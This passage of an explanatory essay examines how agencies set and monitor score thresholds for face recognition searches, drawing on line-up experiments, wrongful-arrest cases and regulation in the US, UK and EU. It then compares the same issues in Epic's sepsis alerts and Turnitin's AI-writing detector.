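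Face examiners have the same difficulty. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, describe an earlier experiment in which more accurate software made examiners less accurate, because it filled the candidate lists with more strangers who were easily mistaken for the person sought. In another experiment, examiners given longer candidate lists accepted more wrong faces and found fewer right ones.

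### Line-ups that contain the best wrong match

Argueta and colleagues tested what happens when police show a witness the top search result. In the United States, a witness commonly sees one photograph of the suspect and five of fillers, people known to be innocent. The researchers recruited 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame and used arrest photographs of Black men.

Participants first learned a man's face by separating four pictures of him from four of similar-looking strangers, which took one to five minutes. After a short break, they saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed him. Each participant did this for six men, following instructions adapted from those used by police in Portland, Oregon.

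Some line-ups contained the right man. For the others, the researchers searched a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images, with no pictures of him, and used the top result as the "suspect". The five fillers for each man stayed the same.

| "Suspect" in the line-up | Picked the "suspect" | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 54.9 per cent | 14.7 per cent | 30.4 per cent |
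| Best wrong match from 500 images | 8.2 per cent | 32.2 per cent | 59.6 per cent |
| Best wrong match from 5,000 | 8.7 per cent | 34.1 per cent | 57.2 per cent |
| Best wrong match from 24,000 | 20.2 per cent | 42.3 per cent | 37.5 per cent |

In a fair line-up, an innocent suspect is no more likely to be chosen than any one filler. Participants picked the wrong match about 1.3 times as often as the average filler when the gallery was smallest, and 2.4 times as often when it was largest. With the largest gallery, then, the wrong match stood out as the man who looked most like the culprit.

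The rise to 20.2 per cent is statistically significant, but it comes from 21 choices in 104 line-ups, and those line-ups used only six different lookalikes. One or two exceptionally close doubles could account for much of the rise. Increasing the gallery from 500 to 5,000 images made almost no difference, so the results don't establish a steady trend. Still, one would expect a rise, since the software also rated the top wrong matches as more similar to the culprit in larger galleries, with average cosine similarity going from 0.18 to 0.25 and then 0.41.

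Real error rates could easily be higher, because participants knew the faces better than most witnesses would. They had studied several clear photographs minutes earlier, whereas a robbery victim may have seen the face for only a few frightened seconds, weeks before.

Police could make the line-up fairer by choosing fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does, perhaps by taking them from the same search. An innocent suspect would then stand out less, but witnesses would also find it harder to recognise a guilty one. This experiment did not test that arrangement.

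The paper also claims, on weaker evidence, that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average confidence of people who picked somebody fell from 5.8 with the 500-image gallery to 5.4 with 5,000 images, then rose to 6.2 with 24,000. Only the difference between the two larger galleries was significant (p = 0.012). The difference between 500 and 24,000 images could easily be chance (p = 0.205).

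These averages also combine people who chose the lookalike with people who chose a filler. In the line-ups from the largest gallery, about two thirds of choices were fillers, so we can't tell from the averages how confident people were about the lookalike. When the right man was in the line-up, people who picked somebody (usually him) were clearly more confident, at 7.5. A court has good reason to worry about confident mistakes, but this experiment doesn't show that a bigger gallery causes more of them.

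### Why the witness does not corroborate the match

Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence only if, for an innocent suspect, the first piece does not make the second more likely. A face search followed by a line-up does not meet this condition. The software selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness is more likely to pick an innocent suspect who was found this way.

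The experiment gives a rough idea of how much remains. Participants picked the right man 54.9 per cent of the time and the best wrong match from the largest gallery 20.2 per cent of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. In the earlier example of a gallery of 19 million, where about 3 per cent of names at a certain score are right, a witness's choice would raise that to about 7 per cent. The true figure may be lower, because 19 million photographs would contain closer lookalikes than 24,000.

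Now suppose phone records place the suspect near the scene at the time of the crime, as they would for nearly every culprit but only one innocent person in 1,000. The probability that the suspect is the culprit rises from 3 to about 97 per cent. The phone evidence is so much stronger because looking like the culprit doesn't make an innocent person's phone more likely to be near the scene.

The same question helps to sort other evidence:

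| Evidence | More likely for an innocent lookalike than for another innocent person? |
|---|---|
| A witness picks the suspect from a line-up | Yes |
| A second officer compares the same two pictures | Yes |
| The suspect fits a description of the culprit's face, age and build | Yes |
| The suspect had the stolen goods | No |
| The suspect's fingerprints were at the scene | No, unless a large search also produced that match |

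In a brief supporting Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based only on a face search is inherently suggestive. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not mentioned a pregnancy when describing the carjacker. That omission was independent evidence that pointed strongly towards innocence.

Investigators sometimes give such evidence too little weight. In Robert Dillon's case, a restaurant employee told police that the man they wanted was a "regular", but Dillon lived five hours away. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, the police did not tell the court about this when they applied for a warrant based on the face match and another employee's choice from a line-up.

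### The arrest of Robert Williams

The same problem led to one of the first publicly known wrongful arrests after a face search in the United States. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police used a still from the shop's camera to search about 49 million photographs and got 243 candidates. Argueta and colleagues recount that an examiner chose the ninth, an outdated driving licence photograph of Robert Williams.

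The 243 candidates were the closest matches, roughly one in every 200,000 images. A search of a gallery that large can be expected to return people who resemble the thief, whether or not he is among them. The software also ranked eight images above Williams's.

Police then showed a line-up to a security contractor who had not seen the theft, only the shop's recording of it. She picked Williams. Her choice was even weaker corroboration than an eyewitness's would have been, because her only memory of the thief came from the same recording as the probe. The software match, the examiner's judgment and the contractor's choice were all based on Williams's resemblance to the thief in that recording, and the police had no independent evidence against him.

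The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from Williams's lawsuit against the city, describes a grainy, badly lit image of a man who was not looking at the camera. It also quotes Detroit's police chief at the time, who testified that the detective's work was "clearly sloppy". Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. The city settled the lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based solely on a face search or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

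### Indiana's rule on line-ups

An Indiana law with a similar restriction took effect in 2026. Police who use face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up unless other evidence also supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. It resembles psychologists' earlier recommendation that, for any line-up, police should have evidence against a person before showing that person's picture to a witness.

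The rule puts the steps in a sensible order, but its value depends largely on what courts accept as "other evidence". If a suspect's height and hairstyle are enough, police could meet the requirement with facts that almost any lookalike would share. The rule would be more useful if judges asked whether resemblance alone could explain the evidence.

If a witness doesn't pick the suspect from an early line-up, that is only limited evidence that the suspect is innocent. In the experiment, participants failed to pick the right man 45 per cent of the time and failed to pick the closest lookalike 80 per cent of the time, so a failure to pick the suspect lowers the odds of guilt by less than half. Checking an alibi would usually be more informative and would not risk creating a mistaken witness.

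### The Kentucky ruling on probable cause

Police in the United States generally need probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Many departments tell officers that a face match is not enough, and the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says the same in a model policy for the state's police. Officers do not always comply. The officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno later testified that the match required corroboration and that there was none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

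On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, let a lawsuit proceed over an arrest that followed a face recognition match. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on Reuters, quotes the judge as writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law.

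The ruling does not establish what happened, because at this stage a judge normally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing. A district court's decision also does not bind judges elsewhere. Woodruff, for example, lost a lawsuit against the Detroit police in 2025, although in that case a victim had picked her picture from a line-up. If other judges treat such a choice as corroboration, police could satisfy the Kentucky principle with the kind of line-up that Indiana now restricts.

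An Ohio judge compared a face match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause by itself. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he excluded evidence obtained with a search warrant that relied on the match. Prosecutors appealed. The comparison is useful because it suggests that police should next check facts that would be unlikely to fit an innocent person.

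Judge Meredith also found good reason to believe that the court would have refused the warrant if Detective Kilmer had fully explained how he came to suspect Osorio. An officer who applies for a warrant after a face search should therefore disclose the size of the gallery, the number of candidates, the suspect's rank, the quality of the picture and any evidence that points to someone else. In Williams's case, the officer would have had to disclose that Williams was ninth of 243 candidates from 49 million photographs, and that the only witness had watched the same recording.

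## Keep the threshold in force after deployment

An officer can tell a judge which threshold a search used only if the agency set one and kept a record of it. The threshold is easy to change because it is usually a single number on a settings page. Whoever lowers it immediately gets more names, while the harm falls on strangers and may never be discovered. An agency therefore needs a named person responsible for the threshold and a way to find out when somebody changes it.

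### Who can change a threshold

Providers, agencies and governments can impose a threshold in several ways, and some of them bind nobody:

| Form | Example | Who can change or ignore it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Amazon's advice that police use 99 | The provider can rewrite it and any customer can ignore it | Probably nobody |
| Default | Rekognition's setting of 80 | Anyone with access to the settings | Someone who compares them with an earlier record |
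| Contract term | Amazon's requirement that a trained person examine the evidence | The provider and customer, or the provider alone if the contract allows it | The provider, if it checks what customers do |
| Limit in the software | Rekognition's face search settings, which raise anything lower than 80 to 80 | Whoever controls the software | Users whose lower settings no longer work |
| Legal duty | A law that sets a maximum error rate | Legislators, and sometimes a regulator | A regulator that can inspect the records, or a person who sues |

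A limit in the software is the hardest safeguard for an individual officer to get around. But many agencies build their own search page on top of the vendor's service, so their programmers control what officers see. Repealing a legal duty is harder than changing a setting, but the duty offers little protection if the regulator never learns what the setting is.

### The sheriff's office in Washington County

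Amazon's best-known police customer was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. In late 2017, its search tool returned up to five arrest photos, each with a similarity above 50 per cent, according to Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017). Early in 2019, Gizmodo asked whether the office followed Amazon's advice to use a 99 per cent threshold. A spokesperson replied, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." Either the office had removed the 50 per cent minimum by then, or that minimum was too low to make a practical difference.

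*How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a 2019 Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald, reports that Chris Adzima, the analyst who built the tool, left out the similarity scores and made it return five faces for every search. When a search returned nobody, Adzima said, deputies wondered whether they had done something wrong. He changed the tool in response, although an empty list is the correct answer when the person isn't in the gallery.

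The office gave Gizmodo a reasonable defence. It said it had treated the results only as leads, never as matches, and that its policy did not allow investigators to take enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its slides also showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. Losing correct identifications is a real drawback, although a single example chosen for a presentation doesn't show how common such cases were, and a threshold of 95 would have kept this one.

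The defence depends on careful review, and the office did little to ensure it. The Daily Herald reports that for training, deputies received an emailed copy of the policy and a short slide presentation. One slide showed that a search for O.J. Simpson had returned a white man with a beard. Deputies could also search with an artist's sketch. They logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018, which produced more than 5,000 candidates at five faces per search. If each list showed five different people, at least four in five candidates were wrong.

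Nobody could say how often the searches led to the right person. Officials spoke of dozens of arrests, but deputies did not have to mention a search in their arrest reports, and a public records request turned up only nine case reports that mentioned one. One detective estimated that the tool helped about 75 per cent of the time. Deputies and public defenders agreed that nobody had yet challenged an arrest by claiming the match was mistaken, but this is only mildly reassuring because defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about.

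Amazon was in the best position to notice that its customer had no threshold, but it declined to tell Gizmodo whether it tracked the thresholds its customers used. It also said that police who ignored its advice to use a 99 per cent threshold were not using the service irresponsibly. Amazon had cited that threshold in its reply to the ACLU, but did not require it, and its leading police customer did not use it. The public learned this from journalists and records requests.

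### The threshold that British police raised and then lowered

The Police National Database was under much tighter central control, since one decision could change the threshold for every force. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK, ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report from the council's documents that the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. The council reversed the change the following month, after forces complained.

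The council accepts in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The documents also record a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and complaints from forces that a tactic which used to work now gave them little of use. In response to concern about errors, the Home Office said that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

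Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. DIGIT reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, acknowledged that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but said this was "more by luck than design".

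The forces may have been right that they lost valuable leads, but the fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't show it. A search counts as producing a possible match whether the names it returns are right or wrong. Two very different situations would give the same fall in 1,000 searches:

| | Clear pictures | Poor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People sought who are in the database | 152 | 500 |
| Low threshold: searches that return the right person | 150 | 450 |
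| Low threshold: searches that return only strangers | 410 | 110 |
| High threshold: searches that return the right person | 140 | 140 |
| High threshold: searches that return only strangers | 0 | 0 |
| Right people lost by raising the threshold | 10 | 310 |

The column for clear pictures uses the rates at which Cognitec's software found people in laboratory tests at thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90. The rates in the column for poor pictures are invented, but a drop of that size is plausible for blurred footage. With clear pictures, the higher threshold loses 10 correct matches and prevents 410 searches that return only strangers, so the council should have kept it. With poor pictures, it loses 310 correct matches and prevents 110 such searches, so the forces have a good case for the lower threshold unless a false match is nearly three times as bad as a miss.

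The council could have found out which situation it was in. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, so the higher threshold would have removed results from roughly 10,500. An analyst could have drawn 300 of those at random and checked how many of the suggested people other evidence later confirmed. If 10 per cent were confirmed, a sample of that size would put the true share between about 7 and 14 per cent. The published accounts of the decision include no such count, only the fall in leads.

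The council could also have varied the threshold by purpose, keeping it high for most suspect searches and allowing a lower one, with a senior officer's approval, for missing people or the most serious crimes.

The reversal also stayed out of public view for more than a year. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, although it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout. The Home Office and the council still refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the database was using.

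### Decide who owns the number

At both Washington County and the national database, the people who wanted more leads could get the threshold lowered without anyone being required to represent the interests of the people in the gallery. The threshold's owner should therefore be someone whose performance doesn't depend on the number of leads, such as a force's scientific adviser or data protection officer. Investigators should be able to request a change but not make it themselves.

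A request to change the threshold should state the old and new values, the reason, and the estimated effect on correct and false matches, both overall and for each demographic group. It should also give a date when the change will lapse unless the owner renews it, so that a threshold lowered for one difficult case doesn't stay low for years. The owner should send a copy to the regulator. If police chiefs had followed this procedure in 2024, they could still have returned to the lower threshold, but they would have had to estimate how many true matches they were recovering and tell the regulator about the bias a year earlier.

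Essex Police provide a more encouraging example. The force paused live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, before the regulator began its audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that a working group and a strategic board were monitoring the risks, but the force had already deployed the system 77 times before the pause, most recently on 26 August 2025. It helps that the force had people with the authority to stop.

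### What to log

An agency can check its threshold in use only if it logs every search, including those that return nobody. Each entry should contain:

- the software version, the threshold and the maximum number of candidates
- the gallery and its size that day
- the reason for the search and the quality band of the picture
- the score and rank of every candidate, and the highest score if nobody reached the threshold
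- the reviewer's decision, and whether the reviewer made it before seeing the score
- what the investigator did next, and who the person in the picture turned out to be

Recording the highest score from a search that returned no candidates lets an analyst work out later what a lower threshold would have returned. Investigators shouldn't see this score, because that would defeat the threshold's purpose. Keeping search records is in some tension with data protection, since police should not keep images for longer than they need them, but an agency can delete the image and keep the numbers.

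The last item is the one agencies most often lack, and without it they tend to count only the errors that cause serious harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, the software returns 49 wrong names, but a good examiner passes on only two, and perhaps neither leads to an arrest. The agency could truthfully report no wrongful arrests even though nearly two thirds of the names its software returned were wrong. If a careless examiner takes over, more wrong names will get through and the same threshold will start to do harm.

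An agency should count a false match whenever the software returns the wrong person at or above the threshold, even if nobody acts on it. A police representative quoted by Computer Weekly in 2025 said that face recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and that there had been no false alerts for several years. The false-alert figure is more useful because it doesn't depend on how well officers handled the alerts.

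Some cases will never be resolved. The agency should report them separately and calculate the error rate twice, once as if all of them were right and once as if all were wrong.

Outsiders can do this for the Metropolitan Police's live alerts because the force publishes figures for every deployment. British police publish no comparable figures for the national database, although it holds photographs of far more people and is the system whose threshold the police lowered.

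### How soon monitoring would catch a problem

False alerts are too rare in a well-run live system to show quickly that the error rate has risen. The Metropolitan Police recorded 17 in a little over nine months, or just under two a month. Suppose a software update doubled that rate. A supervisor who investigated any month with five or more false alerts would have only about a 30 per cent chance of catching the change in a given month. Investigating any six-month period with 18 or more would catch it about five times in six, with roughly a 3 per cent chance of a needless investigation if nothing had changed. The cameras would scan about three million people in those six months.

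The share of searches that return a possible match responds much faster. At 25,000 searches a month, the national database handles about 820 a day. A fall from 56 to 14 per cent would cut the daily number with a possible match from about 460 to about 115 overnight, and the reversal would raise it again just as quickly. A regulator that received only these two daily counts would have known in 2024 that somebody had changed the threshold twice. The counts contain no personal information, so a police force would have little reason to withhold them.

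A change in this share doesn't show whether results have become better or worse. To find out, the agency should keep a fixed set of test searches with known answers and rerun it before installing any update. If the scores have changed, the agency needs to set a new threshold before officers use the new version. The test set should include only people the developer has never seen, and the agency should add recent pictures from time to time because cameras change.

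A gallery can keep growing after the software is deployed. Washington County added about 19,000 jail bookings a year to its 300,000 photographs, according to the Daily Herald. At that pace the gallery would grow by nearly a third in five years. With most algorithms, false matches per search would grow by about the same proportion if the threshold stayed the same. An agency could require a retest whenever the gallery has grown by, say, 10 per cent, which in Washington County would mean about every 19 months.

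### What the UK regulator's audits cover

The ICO's August 2026 report on its audits of police face recognition covers five forces in England and Wales and makes 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. According to Local Government Lawyer, the areas that needed improvement included senior oversight, records of where images come from and who receives them, and checks on accuracy and bias. These are largely what an agency needs to keep a threshold in force, so inconsistent compliance suggests that many forces would struggle to show what effect their settings had.

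The audits are a weaker check on the threshold itself because they assess whether a force follows data protection law, mostly through its policies and records. A force can have good policies and records and still search at a poor threshold that someone else chose. The ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025) rated 64 per cent of the areas examined for retrospective searches as high assurance, 30 per cent as reasonable, and 6 per cent as limited or very limited. The summary is dated August 2025, about three months before the ICO learned of the bias in the national database.

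Outsiders also see little of what the auditors find. Computer Weekly pointed out that the South Wales and Gwent summary gave each recommendation's priority and whether it applied to live or retrospective searches, but no specifics. That would matter less for a system with published thresholds and error counts.

### The Rite Aid order

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated failure to test and monitor face recognition as an unfair business practice. In December 2023 it settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble. The FTC alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. It also alleged that Rite Aid enrolled low-quality pictures, did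 not test the system's accuracy before using it, and did not keep track of false matches afterwards. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology years earlier.

The order bans Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. If it used such a system after that, it would have to test the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, notify the people it enrolled, investigate complaints, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. This is close to a complete monitoring programme, and the order sensibly requires the company to control errors instead of prescribing a confidence threshold.

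However, the order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last shops in 2025. Other retailers can learn from it what the FTC may consider unfair, but the FTC does not supervise police departments, so a sheriff's office that searches without a threshold does not risk FTC action.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act treats most systems that identify people remotely by their faces as high-risk. Providers must make these systems appropriately accurate and state the level of accuracy in the instructions. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A threshold recommended in the instructions could therefore become binding on a police force, unlike the 99 per cent threshold that Amazon recommended.

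The Act's logging rule requires these systems to record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which pictures led to a match and who verified the result. An investigator could use the log to trace a false match to its source. The log would be less useful for estimating misses, because the rule doesn't require the system to keep pictures from searches that found nobody.

At least two competent people must also verify an identification separately before the deployer acts on it. Each might accept 25 per cent of wrong matches, as the untrained volunteers told "same person" did. If their errors were independent, about 6 per cent of wrong matches would get past both. But reviewers can share a mistake, as the FBI's examiners did in the Mayfield case. The rule will protect people best where the second reviewer doesn't know what the first decided. EU or national lawmakers can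 also exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not apply to the deployers that can do the most harm.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack.

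### The framework announced in the UK

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that it would legislate new rules for police use of facial recognition. It promised a statutory code of practice and an independent watchdog, which in extreme cases could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, 2026).

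An injunction would be a much stronger sanction than anything Amazon has threatened over its recommended threshold. But the watchdog could use it only if it knew what a police force was doing, and its right to inspect is still unclear. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said on 17 November that it did not define the watchdog's audit powers or enforcement role. He also asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise, as EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports. The framework is to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet presented to Parliament.

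The framework will cover England and Wales, but forces in Scotland and Northern Ireland also contribute to and use the Police National Database. If only the watchdog enforces the threshold, some users of the database could still search at a lower one, unless the Home Office builds the limit into the shared software.

The government also says that any technology police use must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. A test result applies only to the software at the settings tested. In the laboratory, the Cognitec software made no false matches for any group at a threshold of 0.90 but very unequal ones at 0.80, so it could pass or fail depending on the threshold. The Home Office now describes the replacement algorithm, which forces can adopt from 2027, as without bias. In December 2025 it said more carefully that police could use the algorithm at settings with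 no significant difference between groups. The code of practice could address this by setting a maximum false positive rate for every group in a gallery of the size police search, and by requiring a force to repeat the test before it changes the threshold.

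## Apply the same checks to hospital alerts, AI-writing detectors and chatbot safeguards

Hospitals, universities and AI companies also act on scores from automated systems, and somebody has to choose a threshold for each system. Base rates and the harm caused by errors matter as they do in a police search, but the consequences of a false alarm vary widely, and some are much easier to correct than others.

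| System | Who sets the threshold | What an alert leads to | How a false alarm gets corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | The hospital, sometimes starting from the provider's suggestion | A clinician considers treatment | The clinician examines the patient |
| AI-writing detector | Mostly the provider | A teacher may question or report the student | The student explains the work or shows drafts |
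| Misuse classifier on a chatbot | The AI company | The chatbot withholds an answer | The user looks for the answer elsewhere |
| Age prediction in ChatGPT | OpenAI | The account moves to teenage settings | The user submits a selfie or identity document |

### Epic's sepsis alert and the Michigan test

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software to watch for sepsis. The most widely used program comes from Epic Systems, which also supplies the electronic records that the program reads. Every 15 minutes it calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, based on factors such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. When the score reaches the hospital's threshold, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment.

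*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sepsis model's score is not a probability either.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. They used an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At that threshold the model produced alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An alert was only about twice as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without.

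Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each health system must set its own for each type of user. Different staff do need different thresholds, but no threshold could have fixed a model that separated cases from other patients so poorly. A higher one would have missed more than the two thirds of cases already missed, and a lower one would have flagged more than the 18 per cent of patients already flagged.

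In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. When the Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, the chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without was 63 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

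The model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. Epic cited them as evidence of the model's value, since clinicians might otherwise have missed them. The researchers pointed out that they were only 7 per cent of the sepsis cases, and that to find them the hospital would have had to deal with alerts on nearly 7,000 patients.

### The second version at different hospitals

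Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. These figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. All four had retrained it locally. The researchers worked out which score would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each:

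| Health system | Score that catches 60 per cent of cases | Patients with sepsis | Other patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1 per cent | 17 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4 per cent | 12 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5 per cent | 6 per cent | 25 per cent |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8 per cent | 4 per cent | 20 per cent |

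The new version did better than the old one at every site. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60 per cent of its cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Scores were still not comparable between hospitals after local retraining, so each hospital had to test its own threshold.

Changing the threshold also can't fix the model's early scores. Epic advises against relying on those from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet. At Michigan, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis became septic during that period. The study left them out, so the model caught less than 60 per cent of all cases.

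The benefit of local retraining is uncertain. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the standard, unretrained version on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. At 25, the threshold Epic suggests for a first evaluation, it flagged 62 per cent of sepsis cases, and 14.5 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested a retrained version at Mass General Brigham, another Boston system. At a threshold that flagged 60 per cent of cases, about 20 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That suggests a modest benefit, but the two systems treat different patients, so a fair comparison would run both versions on the same people.

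Even after retraining, the best threshold varied by patient group. Across all of Mass General Brigham's patients, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best threshold was 18, and more than a third of them would still have reached it.

At Tufts, a single threshold produced very different error rates for older and younger patients. Among patients without sepsis, it flagged 32 per cent of those over 69 but fewer than 1 per cent of those under 34. Among patients with sepsis, it missed a third of the older group and about two thirds of the younger group, though the younger group had only 54 cases. The group with more misses has more reason to complain here, unlike in a police search, because a missed case can kill.

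The results also depend on what counts as sepsis. At the model's balanced threshold, 11.4 per cent of the patients flagged at Mass General Brigham had sepsis by the definition used to train the model. By two other definitions, which US health agencies use for quality reporting and surveillance, the shares were 6.8 and 5.9 per cent. A hospital that compares two products therefore has to check that their providers used the same definition.

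### What clinicians do with the alerts

Most of these studies count each patient once, but clinicians receive alerts throughout a stay. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score of 25 or more. It did only 4 per cent of the time, which means 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when they counted each patient once.

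Hospitals often mute further alerts for a few hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this. They found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, though it did not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the model was hardly better than chance at identifying patients about to develop sepsis. They suggest that an early false alarm mutes a later, correct alert. A hospital that mutes alerts should test its threshold with the muting switched on.

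A low share of correct alerts can be acceptable if checking a patient is quick. With six false alerts for each true one, the system is worth having if finding a case early does more than six times as much good as a needless check does harm. That is plausible if each alert prompts a nurse to take a second look, but much less so if each alert leads to antibiotics.

Trials suggest that the response to an alert matters at least as much as the score behind it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, another review, includes a trial in which about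 39 per cent of patients got the early treatment with or without a visible septic-shock alert. In a third study, a high score for general deterioration triggered a meeting between a nurse and doctor to discuss the patient. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need more intensive care than patients just below it.

Patients can't easily contest an alert they don't know about, but they have less need to, because a clinician can examine them before treating them. Hospitals also have a large advantage over police forces, since the patient's record usually shows within days whether the alert was right. Tufts and Mass General Brigham both ran the model without showing clinicians the scores and compared its predictions with what happened. This test is most reliable before the alerts go live because, as Wong and colleagues warn, an alert may prompt a doctor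 to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

### What AI-writing detectors promise

An AI-writing detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Turnitin, which many universities use to check student work, reports the percentage of a document that it attributes to AI. A score of 40 per cent therefore does not directly measure the chance that the student cheated.

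Turnitin sets the minimum score that its reports display. Since July 2024, they have shown an asterisk instead of a number for scores below 20 per cent, to avoid false accusations, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide. Above that level, the company says it wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of human-written documents. The false positive rate for individual sentences is higher, at about 4 per cent, according to *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* by Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer.

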